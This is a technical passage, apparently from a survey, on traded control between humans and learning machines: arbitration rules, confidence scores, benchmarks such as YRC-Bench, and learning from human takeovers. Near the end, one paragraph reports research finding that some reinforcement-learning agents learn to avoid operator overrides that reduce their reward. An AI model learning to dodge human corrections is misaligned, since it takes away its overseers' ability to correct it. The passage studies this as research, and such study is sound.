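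The two drivers have different strengths by design. The machine learned by standard reinforcement learning on journeys that began with no traffic, so it is close to optimal on those journeys and poor among cars. The simulated human looks at the three cells ahead, misjudges the cost of each by a random amount, and heads for the one that seems to have the lowest cost. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and there are only two cells to choose from, this human prefers grass to clear road 24% of the time, but prefers a cell with a car to clear road about once in 5,000 times.

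With one team and 20,000 journeys of 10 steps, UCRL2-MC learned to leave empty roads to the machine and to bring in the human as traffic increased. It used the human more in heavy traffic when human control and handovers carried no penalty. Its regret grew sublinearly and was about the same as UCRL2's.

Regret grew linearly for both the human alone and the machine alone. Balazadeh and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, but more knowledge would not help a driver who never gives up control. On the clear-or-busy road with x = 2, the cost per step is 1.45 under the best rule, 2 under manual control and 3 under full autonomy. Manual control therefore adds 0.55 to the regret at every step, and full autonomy adds 1.55. A single driver avoids linear regret only if the best rule would leave that driver in charge throughout.

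The ten-team test paired the same machine with ten simulated humans, some much more accurate than others. Over 5,000 journeys per team, UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret than ten separate copies of UCRL2. The comparison put UCRL2 at some disadvantage, because each copy learned from scratch where the car goes when the machine drives. All ten teams used the same machine, so the copies could have pooled this data.

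A second simulation supports the result. It used RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer moves along a row of six positions and does best by always heading right. Sharing helped with three to ten teams, and helped a great deal with a hundred. UCRL2-MC also did better than UCRL2 within a single team as the number of agents rose to ten, which fits the bounds, since there were only two actions to learn about. Raising the number of actions from 2 to 16 made UCRL2-MC worse relative to UCRL2, though not drastically.

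Both simulations used simulated humans that react instantly, have no memory and never tire. Balazadeh and colleagues say a real system might have to model the difference in reaction times between people and machines.

### When exploration is dangerous

In the simulation, a bad choice of driver incurs a cost of at most 10 on the next cell, and a new journey soon begins. On a real road, it could cause a fatal crash. Optimism makes this problem worse because it favours whichever driver the learner knows least about. By journey 5,000 of the simulation, with δ = 0.05, the formula for β means that the learner must observe the machine about 45 times in a given state before ruling out that it always chooses the best action there. The learner must observe an action about 700 times before ruling out anything about what follows. A designer can reduce these numbers by using smaller radii, but the guarantee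 then no longer holds.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying every behaviour. They give the example of two untested actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The learner has no way to know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside help.

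Their learner gets this help from a mentor, who shows it what to do in unfamiliar situations. It asks before acting in such situations, whereas UCRL2-MC favors exploring them. In traded control, the mentor could be the human driver. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than T, even when some errors are irreversible. However, they measure regret against the mentor acting alone, so a learner could satisfy this guarantee while missing most of what a better machine could add. The guarantee would also be worth little if the mentor were reckless.

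The same method removes the need for a small, finite set of states. A driver never meets the same traffic twice, so Plaut and colleagues assume a measure of similarity that lets knowledge carry over between nearby states. Learning is slow when it takes many numbers to describe a state. If it takes n numbers, the bound on regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 5, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4,000 times as many steps, compared with four times as many under √T growth.

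Another approach sets a limit on how much exploration may cost. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, present two optimistic algorithms that, with high probability, never break a performance limit based on an existing policy. For traded control, that policy could be manual control. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* quotes the extra regret that such a limit adds for one algorithm:

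L³|S||A| · Δ₀ / ( κ(κ + Δ₀) )

Here |A| is the number of choices open to the learner, Δ₀ is how far the existing policy falls short of the best one, and κ is the loss the designer will tolerate. The extra regret from caution doesn't grow with the number of journeys, so over a long enough period it adds little per journey. But when κ is small, halving it roughly doubles the extra regret, so a designer who tolerates almost no loss must accept very slow learning. A limit on average performance can also allow a rare disaster, as long as the other journeys go well.

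A learner can use recordings instead of exploring live. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) starts with records of an expert's states and actions in one environment and records of states alone in another. For example, a fleet of cars with sensors might supply steering data from one city, and dashcams might supply video from a new one. The algorithm finds several policies that all fit the expert's recorded actions. It follows one of them and stops as soon as any of a few selected others would act differently. The resulting policy rarely stops in the original environment, and does nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after stopping, which may be where most of the danger lies if control passes to a driver who isn't ready.

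Recordings also save the human's time. UCRL2-MC can learn about a person only while that person is driving. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) sets a task in which the machine trains without interacting with the expert, then has to decide when to ask for help in a changed environment. The benchmark uses simulated experts, so it does not show how well such a rule would suit a particular person.

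### Drivers who change

UCRL2-MC gives old and new observations the same weight. If a driver is careless on 10% of the first 1,000 steps in some state and on 40% of the next 200, the estimated rate is only 15%. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often change their behaviour when control switches, contrary to their assumption.

Recent work on this problem comes mostly from learning to defer, in which a program either classifies a case itself or passes it to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. When an expert's accuracy changes over time like this, the best rule compares the program's chance of being right with the expert's chance at that moment. Mou and colleagues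 estimate the expert's chance with a neural network that tracks the expert's recent successes and failures.

In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, this method was consistently more accurate than a standard one that ignored time. But the program gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it passes on. If it stops passing cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that a break has helped. The same problem arose with the unlucky human, but here even a well-tested estimate can go out of date.

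*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead expands the state to include the number of cases the expert has already handled. In its model, the expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines. Each deferral therefore affects the expert's later accuracy, which makes the choice an MDP even though the next image doesn't depend on the last answer. The program learns by reinforcement learning, with penalties that rise whenever the human's share of the work leaves a chosen range. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same human share, and it handled fatigue patterns that were absent from its training. All the experts were simulated, and they recovered only between sessions.

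*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' availability and reliability to change from round to round, and aims for sublinear regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Achieving this does not guarantee that the learner adapts to the changes. If an expert is excellent in the morning and poor in the afternoon, a learner that never notices the difference could still match a fixed strategy that ignores the time of day.

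These deferral studies deal with changes in the human better than they deal with driving, where a poor action also makes the next situation harder. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) keep that link between steps and allow the human's policy to be unknown and to depend on the whole history. They avoid modeling that policy by learning a single number, ε, instead of a rule for every state. At each step the machine scores the possible actions, and the human chooses among those whose scores are roughly within ε of the best. The human can choose any action when ε = 1 and has almost no choice when ε = 0.

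The algorithm tries values of ε in complete games, discards ranges that do clearly worse and tests the remaining ones more finely. In a game about containing wildfires, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds. With the best value of ε, they scored about 30% higher than people playing unaided and over 2% higher than the machine alone. The human acts at every step within limits set by the machine, so this isn't traded control, but it shows that learning from real people is practical when ε is the only number to learn. UCRL2-MC must estimate the human's behaviour separately in each of 1,875 states.

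## Handing over control when the machine is unsure

A machine can also decide when to hand over without learning anything about the human. It scores its own certainty in the present state and gives up control if the score is too low:

μ(s) = M if g(s) ≥ θ, otherwise H

Here g(s) is the confidence score and θ is the threshold. The rule needs no estimate of π_H and no transition probabilities, so a designer can apply it in states that neither driver has ever visited, but the designer has to choose g and θ. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes how a robot that can call on an outside expert makes mistakes if it asks too rarely and overloads the expert if it asks too often.

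### Scores from the action probabilities

The cheapest scores reuse numbers that the policy computes anyway. A neural network that chooses among a few actions usually outputs a raw number z_a for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

π_M(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The highest of these probabilities can serve as the confidence score, and so can the margin, which is the gap between the two highest. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

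entropy = −Σ_a π_M(a | s) ln π_M(a | s)

The entropy of the policy's action distribution is 0 if one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln |A|, if all actions are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so the machine hands control to the operator when entropy is above a limit.

These measures can disagree, as some invented probabilities for a car with four actions show:

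| | Stay | Left | Right | Brake | Highest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Lorry ahead | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Fog | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.29 |

For the lorry, the two likely actions contribute 0.352 and 0.357 to the entropy and the two unlikely ones contribute 0.105 each, for a total of 0.92. A rule that hands over control when the highest probability is below 0.5 does so for both the lorry and the fog. A rule that hands over when the margin is below 0.1 does so only for the lorry, and one that hands over when the entropy is above 1 does so only in fog.

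None of these rules is right in general, because the probabilities don't show why they are spread out. The car may split its probability between left and right because both are safe ways round the lorry, in which case it makes no difference who drives. The same probabilities could also come from a car that has crashed on half its attempts on each side.

Converting logits to probabilities also discards their overall size. Logits of 5, 2, 2 and 2 give the first action a probability of 0.87, and so do logits of 1, −2, −2 and −2. Danesh and colleagues therefore also tested the highest logit and the logarithm of Σ exp(z_a), known as an energy score. The energy score is 5.14 for the larger logits and 1.14 for the smaller ones. Both measures could help identify unfamiliar situations if familiar ones produce larger logits overall.

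A probability of 0.9 means that the machine chooses this action 90% of the time, not that the action has a 90% chance of being right. Designers often reward a learner for keeping its probabilities spread out, so that it keeps exploring. Increasing this reward can produce a machine that drives about as well but has lower confidence scores everywhere. A handover threshold that works for one version of the software may therefore be useless for the next.

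### Low value is not the same as doubt

A machine that learns the values of its moves can instead compare them with a threshold. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. With three discs, the puzzle has 27 states and at most three moves from each. If the value of the learning program's best move was below the threshold, an expert program made the move.

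Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, and the discount factor was 0.8. If the game ends at the goal, a fully trained program therefore values the best move from n moves away at 100 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is 100 from one move away and 26 from seven. A threshold of 50 would trigger a request for help on the first three moves of the seven-move solution, even though the program had learned the whole solution. Those moves have low values because the goal is distant, rather than because the best move is uncertain.

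In the experiments, the untrained program needed on the order of 100 moves alone and about 10 when the expert took every second turn. Letting the program ask for help gave results similar to fixed turns. Bennetot and colleagues attribute this to their rather simple trigger for requesting help, and suggest measuring uncertainty about the next action instead.

### Distance from the training data

A network's outputs are least reliable in situations unlike those in its training, so another approach is to measure unfamiliarity directly. The designer could store the training states and find the distance from the current state to the nearest one. This works well when the state is a short list of speeds and positions but poorly when it is a camera image, since images of the same junction in sun and in rain differ in almost every pixel.

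Deep SVDD, the method that Danesh and colleagues tested, trains a second network to map familiar states to points close to a fixed centre. A new state's unfamiliarity score is the distance from its point to the centre. The network's input can be the raw observation, the features inside the machine's policy, the policy's action probabilities, or any combination of these.

The distance score measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which can differ from how difficult it is. A car that has never seen a purple lorry can still brake well behind one. On the clear-or-busy road from earlier, the machine is careless on 60% of busy steps, but if it had already driven thousands of them, the distance score would be low on every one.

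Trading control also creates unfamiliar situations for the machine. A human driver may hand the car back in a lane or at a speed that the machine would never have chosen. Danesh and colleagues point out that a machine trained without an expert faces these situations in addition to any change in the environment.

### Disagreement among repeated passes

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Designers normally stop using dropout after training. If they keep using it, the network gives a slightly different output each time it processes the same state, and the amount of variation can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

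The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. An ordinary network has a single set of weights w. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, which favours those that fit the training data, and it averages their predictions:

π̄(a | s) = ∫ π_w(a | s) p(w | data) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Each pass with random units switched off is like a network whose weights come from an approximation to p(w | data), so the average over n passes approximates the integral. A measure of how much the passes π₁, …, π_n disagree is

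D(s) = entropy of the average − average entropy of the single passes

Suppose the passes average to 50% left and 50% right, which has an entropy of 0.69. If every pass gives 50–50, each pass has the same entropy as the average, and D is 0. If half the passes give 99% left and the other half 99% right, each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so D is about 0.64. A score computed from the averaged probabilities alone is the same in both cases.

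When every pass gives 50–50, the uncertainty is probably aleatoric, meaning that more training data would not remove it. When the passes give conflicting results, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. Handing over because of aleatoric uncertainty alone gains nothing. If there is a 0.3 chance of a stopped lorry round the bend, the human faces the same odds. Epistemic uncertainty is a better reason to hand over, because the human may have the experience that the machine lacks.

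Dropout has some practical drawbacks. Twenty passes take about twenty times as much computing as one, and the robot-arm system of Zhou and colleagues decides who is in control 15 to 20 times a second, so it would need 300 to 400 passes a second. The spread also depends on what share of the units the designer switches off, so it has no natural scale. And because all the passes share training data, they can all give the same wrong answer.

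Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Traded Control of Human–Machine Systems for Sequential Decision-Making Based on Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian neural network with dropout for arbitration, so that uncertainty and security constraints affect who acts. Their system also has an "autonomous boundary" and a "credibility assessment". Judging by the names, the first limits where the machine may act alone, roughly like the threshold θ, and the second assesses how far to trust a decision, roughly like the score g.

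Zhang and colleagues report that their method improved decision-making performance in experiments on what they call machine traded control and human traded control, though they describe the results as preliminary. The work shows that dropout-based arbitration can be built into a reinforcement-learning system, but it is weak evidence that dropout is a better trigger than the scores that take less computation.

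### Choosing the threshold

One way to set θ is to let the machine drive for a while, record its scores and pick a percentile. If θ is at the 10th percentile, the machine would have handed over control on about 10% of those steps. The percentile controls the operator's workload only while conditions stay the same. In a new city, the machine may score below θ on 40% of steps, and the operator will then have four times as much driving to do.

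The simple rule also ignores who had control at the previous step, so control can change hands several times a second if the score hovers around θ. The hysteresis used in the cost-based rule also fixes this problem. For example, the machine might hand over when its highest action probability falls below 0.5 and take control back only when it rises above 0.7. A wider gap between the thresholds means fewer handovers, but the human keeps driving for longer after the difficulty has passed.

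### A benchmark for yielding and requesting control

The designer can tune a threshold only on situations available in advance, but the threshold matters most in situations that no one anticipated. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this difficulty. YRC stands for "yield and request control", the choice at each step of whether the machine or an expert acts. duo-ai's *Problem setting* calls this perhaps the simplest setting of its kind, but adds that using the other party extremely sparingly remains an open challenge.

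The machine masters its training tasks alone and can use the expert only when the tasks change, at which point using the expert carries a penalty. The arbitration rule can use the state and internal signals from the machine's policy, but no internal signals from the expert. Unlike many earlier systems, which could only request help, the rule must also decide when the help should end.

The preprint covers 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. In one maze, the machine learns to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, and is then tested on an 8 × 8 grid. In the other tests, the video games are harder than in training, and the robot arm handles objects with new colours and shapes.

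#### How the score works

The benchmark uses rewards, so higher scores are better. Let R̄ be the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks. Each time the expert acts, the benchmark subtracts a control cost, in the sense used earlier, of w·R̄ from the team's reward, where w is between 0 and 1. The benchmark measures the average total reward at several values of w and takes the area under the resulting curve, so that a rule can't do well just because it suits one value of w.

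For example, suppose the expert earns 10 per game and the machine earns 4. If the expert always acts, the team keeps 10 × (1 − w), and the area under this line as the penalty w goes from 0 to 1 is 5. The machine acting alone incurs no penalty, so its area is 4. In general, never asking beats always asking when the machine earns more than half as much as the expert.

Suppose a coin flip determines who acts at each step. If half the help brings half the benefit, the team earns 7 before the penalty for using the expert is subtracted, and the area is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, which is worse than always asking. The coin flip beats always asking only if the team earns more than 7.5 before the penalty, so the first few interventions must be worth more than the later ones. This could happen if the machine tends to get stuck in a corner and a single good move frees it.

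#### Tuning without the expert

The real expert and the test tasks are unavailable during training, so Danesh and colleagues simulate them. They train a weaker copy of the machine, giving it half the training in the mazes and games and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. On the training tasks, this copy stands in for the machine, and the fully trained machine stands in for the expert. To tune a threshold on the action probabilities, they run the weaker copy 64 times, take every tenth percentile of its confidence scores as a candidate and keep the best.

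The simulation is imperfect because a fully trained machine in an unfamiliar place may be just as wrong as a half-trained one but much more confident. The half-trained machine's probabilities are probably spread out because it hasn't yet learned what to do. This difference did little harm in the tests. When Danesh and colleagues gave the tuning procedure access to the real test conditions, results barely improved except in two of the video games.

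However, the 19 environments are a favourable sample. Danesh and colleagues excluded those in which they couldn't make the weakened copy perform at a suitable level, and they observed that their tuning procedure did badly in many of them. The procedure also requires some knowledge of how well the machine performs on the test tasks. A car maker might get this from a short trial in the new city, but the city would then no longer be entirely unknown.

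#### What the comparison found

The preprint compares 23 methods. Seven of these appear to be versions of an oracle, a rule trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the real expert present. The oracle would not be allowed as a solution, but it gives a rough idea of what is achievable. The other methods are five scores computed from the action probabilities and logits, seven versions of Deep SVDD, a rule that calls the expert at random with a tuned frequency, and three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a fair coin.

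No method had the highest score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. This is roughly what chance would produce, since the most frequent winner among 16 equally good methods would most likely have 3 wins in 19 environments. The result gives a designer little reason to prefer any of the methods without testing it on the task at hand, though it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

Asking for help at random, at a tuned frequency, did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods tuned on the weakened machine, including this one, outperformed the fixed rules in 14 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did at least as well as any of them. A designer who wants to show that a confidence score is useful should therefore compare it with random requests at the same frequency. Comparing it only with full autonomy would not separate the benefit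 of the score from the benefit of having any help at all.

Confidence scores came close to the oracle in three environments: a climbing game, a maze with lava, where a fatal step sits next to safe ones, and the maze with the key and the door, where a threshold on the highest logit matched the oracle. They did much worse on the robot-arm tasks. In packing pairs of objects, the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best threshold rule 0.73, and the gaps in the other four tasks ranged from about 21% to 40%.

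Danesh and colleagues conclude that the rules are too simple. Replacing them with the oracle's neural networks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. The packing task supports this conclusion, because the weakest oracle there used only the machine's action probabilities, which several of the threshold rules reduce to one number. A neural network can learn, for instance, that a 60% preference is safe for one movement but a sign of trouble for another.

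But the oracle also had the advantage of practising on the test tasks with the real expert. Some of the gain may come from that practice, and a designer without such access might not get it. Testing the same neural networks without access to the test tasks would separate the two explanations. The benchmark's software allows this, and Danesh and colleagues suggest it for future work.

The simulated experts in the mazes and games had trained on the test tasks until they stopped improving, and those in the robot-arm tasks followed hand-written rules. The score does not penalize switching, so a handover rule can swap control at every step.

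### Whether the human would do better

A confidence score describes only the machine, but a handover makes sense only if the human is likely to do better. On the busy stretch of the earlier example, a careless action has a cost of 10, and the machine is careless 60% of the time and the human 20%. Over one step, ignoring the switching cost, human control reduces the expected cost by (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = 4 and adds 0.5 for the human's time. If the human were careless 58% of the time, the reduction would be only 0.2, less than the added 0.5, so the machine should keep control. The machine is equally unsure in both cases, so no threshold on its confidence can give the right decision in both.

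YRC-Bench largely hides this problem because its experts were made to be good at the test tasks, so they could nearly always help when the machine was in trouble. These conditions favour a rule that ignores the human's ability, yet the confidence scores still often fell well short of the oracle. The scores would probably do worse with a tired or inexperienced operator.

The score also doesn't account for how much a mistake matters. Suppose the machine makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the human on 0.1%. On a mountain road where a mistake costs 1,000, putting the human in charge reduces the expected cost by 9 per step. In a car park where a mistake costs 1, the reduction is only 0.009. In *Human-Agent Shared-Control Based Training Scheme for Efficient Robotic Tadpole Navigation*, Shi, Chao and colleagues combine a learned policy for a swimming robot with arbitration that takes risk into account.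 Rules based on expected future cost, such as that of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, account for both the stakes and the human's ability, but they require data that confidence rules don't need.

Finally, a machine can be confidently wrong. Suppose a car is trained in a city where a green sign always hangs over the correct lane. Following the sign and following the correct lane are the same thing in training, so the car cannot learn which one matters. In another city, where green signs mark the bus lane, its policy may give a probability of 0.99 to following the sign. The margin is then wide and the entropy low, and all the passes under dropout may agree. Even the distance from the training data may be small, since the car has seen many green signs and lanes.

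The oracles provide some evidence that a machine's internal signals leave out useful information. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles given the raw observation did better than those given only the machine's internal features or action probabilities. All the oracles had the same access to the expert and the test tasks, so the difference comes from the inputs. Danesh and colleagues infer that a machine trained only to act alone learns little easily usable information about its own uncertainty. The difference was smaller in the grid mazes, where the observation is simple and the internal features already capture most of it.

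### Software agents that ask questions

A software agent may be unsure because its instructions are incomplete. In that case, the person who wrote them has an advantage, however skilled the agent is. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents notice when their instructions are incomplete. Its tasks contain obstacles, such as missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictions, that appear only as the agent works. Tests that reward only correct execution give an agent the same score for guessing luckily as for asking.

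The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, with recall, the share of obstacles that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a project has 10 obstacles. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers 8 of the obstacles has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.8 and an Ask-F1 of 0.53. An agent that asks only 3 questions, all necessary, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an Ask-F1 of 0.46. An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything or by guessing silently.

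An agent that asks a question carries on with the work once it has the answer, so asking isn't quite the same as trading control. But the choice of when to interrupt a person is similar, and it depends on penalties that Ask-F1 leaves out. If the penalty is 1 for a question and 100 for a missed obstacle, the agent with 20 questions and 2 misses totals 220, and the one with 3 questions and 7 misses totals 703. If the penalty for a missed obstacle is only 1, the totals are 22 and 10, and the agent that asked less does better.

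## Training a machine policy that holds control only part of the time

An arbitration rule can only select between the human and the machine policy π_M it is given, so the designer may gain more by training a better π_M. Designers usually train π_M to do the whole task alone, but the policy that performs best alone doesn't always perform best when it shares control with a human.

### Why a good solo driver can be a poor partner

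A neural network with limited size and training data can't be excellent everywhere, and making it more careful in one situation may make it less careful in another. On the clear-or-busy road from earlier, the machine is never careless on clear steps but is careless on 60% of busy ones. Suppose the designer could have trained the same network to be careless on 5% of clear steps and 35% of busy ones. The human costs 2.5 per busy step, including the control cost. Leaving out handovers, which add the same amount in both cases, the costs per step are:

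| | Machine on clear road | Machine on busy road | Machine drives everywhere | Machine drives when clear, human when busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round machine | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Clear-road specialist | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.25 |

Training for full autonomy would produce the all-round machine, because its cost is a third lower when it drives alone. But the specialist works better with a human driver, because the human drives on the busy roads where the specialist is weak.

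A machine that trains alone also gets little practice in the unfamiliar states in which a human may hand over control.

The designer can't pick the right training states in advance, because they depend on the arbitration rule, and the best rule depends on the machine policy. Straitouri and colleagues describe this circularity as one of the main challenges. Alternating between improving the policy and improving the rule can get stuck. If the first rule gives every busy stretch to the human, the machine never trains on busy roads, and the updated rule keeps giving them to the human, even if a trained machine would have driven better there.

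### Training the policy and the rule together

The method of Straitouri and colleagues trains both at once. It is an actor-critic method: the actor is the policy π_M, and the critic is a second network that estimates future costs, so that the actor can move towards actions that cost less. Let q(s, a) be the expected cost of action a and everything after it under the current policy and rule. Each driver then has an option value:

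Q(s, M) = c_c(M) + Σ_a π_M(a | s) · q(s, a)

Q(s, H) = c_c(H) + Σ_a π_H(a | s) · q(s, a)

The arbitration rule gives control to the driver with the lower option value. During training, it occasionally picks a driver at random so that both continue to be tried. The comparison is the same as in backward induction without a switching cost, except that the critic estimates the values, so the rule needs no separate network.

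Changing π_M also changes the rule that assigns control, but Straitouri and colleagues prove that the update for π_M can ignore this effect. At the point where the rule switches between human and machine, both have the same expected cost, so shifting that point slightly has no first-order effect on the expected cost.

Stage one uses only records of the human driving alone, so no untrained machine has to go on the road. These records contain the human's mix of actions and states, so the method corrects for this by giving each recorded action an importance weight of π_M(a | s) / π_H(a | s). In the earlier lorry example, the human changes lane 20% of the time. If the machine would do so 60% of the time, a recorded lane change gets a weight of 3 and a recorded decision to stay gets a weight of 0.5.

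A further weight corrects for the mix of states, so that states the team would reach more often than the human did alone count for more. This weight is the product of the ratios at earlier steps of the journey, with a ratio of 1 wherever the rule would have left the human in charge. Three recorded lane changes in a row give a factor of 27, so a few unusual journeys can dominate the training. If the human never takes some action, no weight can make up for the missing data.

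The published formula for weighting states in the policy update appears to contain a slip. According to the proof in the appendix, the weight should be zero in states the human controls, because π_M has no effect there, but the theorem applies two of the matrices in the opposite order. As a result, the algorithm can keep adjusting π_M in those states. It also gives too little weight to states where the machine has just taken over from the human, even though a partner policy particularly needs to learn about them.

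Stage two avoids this problem by updating π_M only on steps where the machine has control. The human and the machine drive together under the current switching rule while training continues. The data come from the team, so they need no importance weights and already reflect the effects of switching.

### Three simulated driving scenarios

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on a version of the three-lane road described earlier, with journeys of 20 steps and a view of the next six rows. The simulated human heads for whichever next cell seems cheapest and mistakes one type of obstacle for clear road. In two scenarios the machine has a blind spot of its own:

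| Scenario | Human overlooks | Machine overlooks | Control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | cars | grass | none |
| II | cars | nothing | 1 for the machine |
| III | grass, and also cars on the step of a switch | stones | 1 for the human |

Stage one used 60,000 recorded journeys, and stage two added 100,000 live ones, or 200,000 in scenario III. The comparisons included the human alone, a machine trained to drive alone, and FixSwitch, which learns an arbitration rule for a fixed machine policy that was trained to drive alone.

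In scenario I, the jointly trained team had lower costs than either driver alone, and the machine held control for about 45% of each journey. Scenario II represents a human who wants to stay in charge, so machine control carries a cost even though this machine can recognise every obstacle. The machine's share fell to about 25%, and the rule gave it control only to avoid danger. The team again did better than either driver alone.

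FixSwitch did about as well as joint training in both scenarios. The results therefore show that trading control helps, but not that the machine needs to train for it. Joint training may add little because the machine's blind spot is built in. Training can't make it better at seeing grass by making it worse at something else, so it has little room to specialise.

Joint training had a clear advantage only in scenario III, where the human briefly overlooks cars after a switch. In one example, FixSwitch handed control to the human because the machine couldn't detect a stone ahead. The human then overlooked a car in the next lane. Cars carry a higher penalty than stones, so the handover made things worse. The jointly trained system had adapted to the human's lapses and left the machine in control.

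A better arbitration rule might have achieved some of this without retraining the machine. The rule in these tests depends only on the road, so it treats a human who has just taken over the same as one who has been driving for a while. A rule that also depended on the previous controller d⁻, as that of Balazadeh and colleagues does, could learn to hand over a step before the danger. Scenario III doesn't test such a rule. Each method also ran only once per scenario, with a simulated human whose lapse always lasts one step.

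### Learning in the shadow of an existing controller

Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, start with a controller that already works reasonably well, such as a hand-written program or a human operator. A learner then trains in "shadow mode". At every step, the controller and the learner each propose an action, and the system carries out one of them.

In one version, the learner outputs a number between 0 and 1 along with its proposed action, and takes control for that step if the number is above a threshold. This makes the arbitration rule part of the learned policy, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the rule together with the rest of the policy. In the other, the critic scores the human's proposed action and the learner's, and the learner takes control if its own action scores higher.

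The test task is to move a point across a square to a goal, usually with an obstacle in the square. The existing controller moves the point straight towards the goal and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way. Reaching the goal earns 500 points, and each step subtracts 1. In each training run, the controller moves the point for a random number of steps before the learner takes over, so the learner can practise from useful positions that it couldn't yet reach by itself.

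Without the controller, the learner failed. It learned nothing when rewarded only for reaching the goal. When also rewarded for getting closer, it learned to approach the goal but not to reach it precisely.

The version with the extra output also failed at first. When only reaching the goal earned a reward, the learner left everything to the controller, so the team did no better than the controller alone. This probably happened because an untrained learner does harm whenever it takes over, so the extra output soon drops below the threshold and the system stops trying the learner's proposals, as happened with the unlucky human driver earlier.

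Giving the learner either an extra reward for approaching the goal or a penalty for proposing actions far from the controller's solved the problem. The penalty probably helps because it keeps the learner's proposals sensible while the controller is acting. With either change, the team clearly outperformed the controller. The version that compared scores worked without either change, though its results were slightly worse.

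The controller still chose over 90% of the actions, and the learner took over mainly behind the obstacle. The learner couldn't do the task alone, but it was useful because it had learned a small part of it. If the controller were a human, choosing 90% of the actions would be a heavy workload. The designer would have to add a penalty for human control, and the learner would then need to learn more of the task.

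### What a takeover tells the learner

In much robot training, a human operator decides when control switches, watching the robot and taking over when something goes wrong. The learning algorithm then has to infer from these takeovers how the policy should change.

The most basic error is to credit the learner's action with the result of the human's action. Suppose a robot is about to push a plug sideways when the operator takes over and lowers it into the socket. If the record pairs the robot's intended action with the result, the robot will learn that pushing sideways inserts the plug. The record must contain the action the system carried out. For this reason, Gassert and Althoff record the controller's action in place of the learner's.

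The choice of algorithm can also affect whether the machine learns to avoid its operator's corrections. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP so that the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, as it does when an operator overrides the machine. They find that some common algorithms completely ignore such changes, while others learn to avoid the changes that reduce their reward.

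*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways researchers have interpreted takeovers. In DAgger (2011), an expert gives the right action for states that the learner has reached. In HG-DAgger (2019), the human decides when to take over, and the robot learns to copy the corrections. Sirius also treats takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot, and reweights the training data accordingly. RLIF, a later method, relies less on the quality of the correction and penalizes the learner at the moment the human steps in.

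Copying people's corrections works best if they correct well, and blaming the robot's latest action for a takeover works best if people react at once. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers judged each action using value estimates from separately trained reference policies. The robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the steps leading up to takeovers.

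The corrections were also worse than both the reference policy's actions and the same kind of human input in full demonstrations. Some differed from what the robot eventually learned because there were several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or right. A takeover therefore suggests that something went wrong shortly before it, but it doesn't show which action caused the problem or that the human's action was the best available.

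### HIL-SERL

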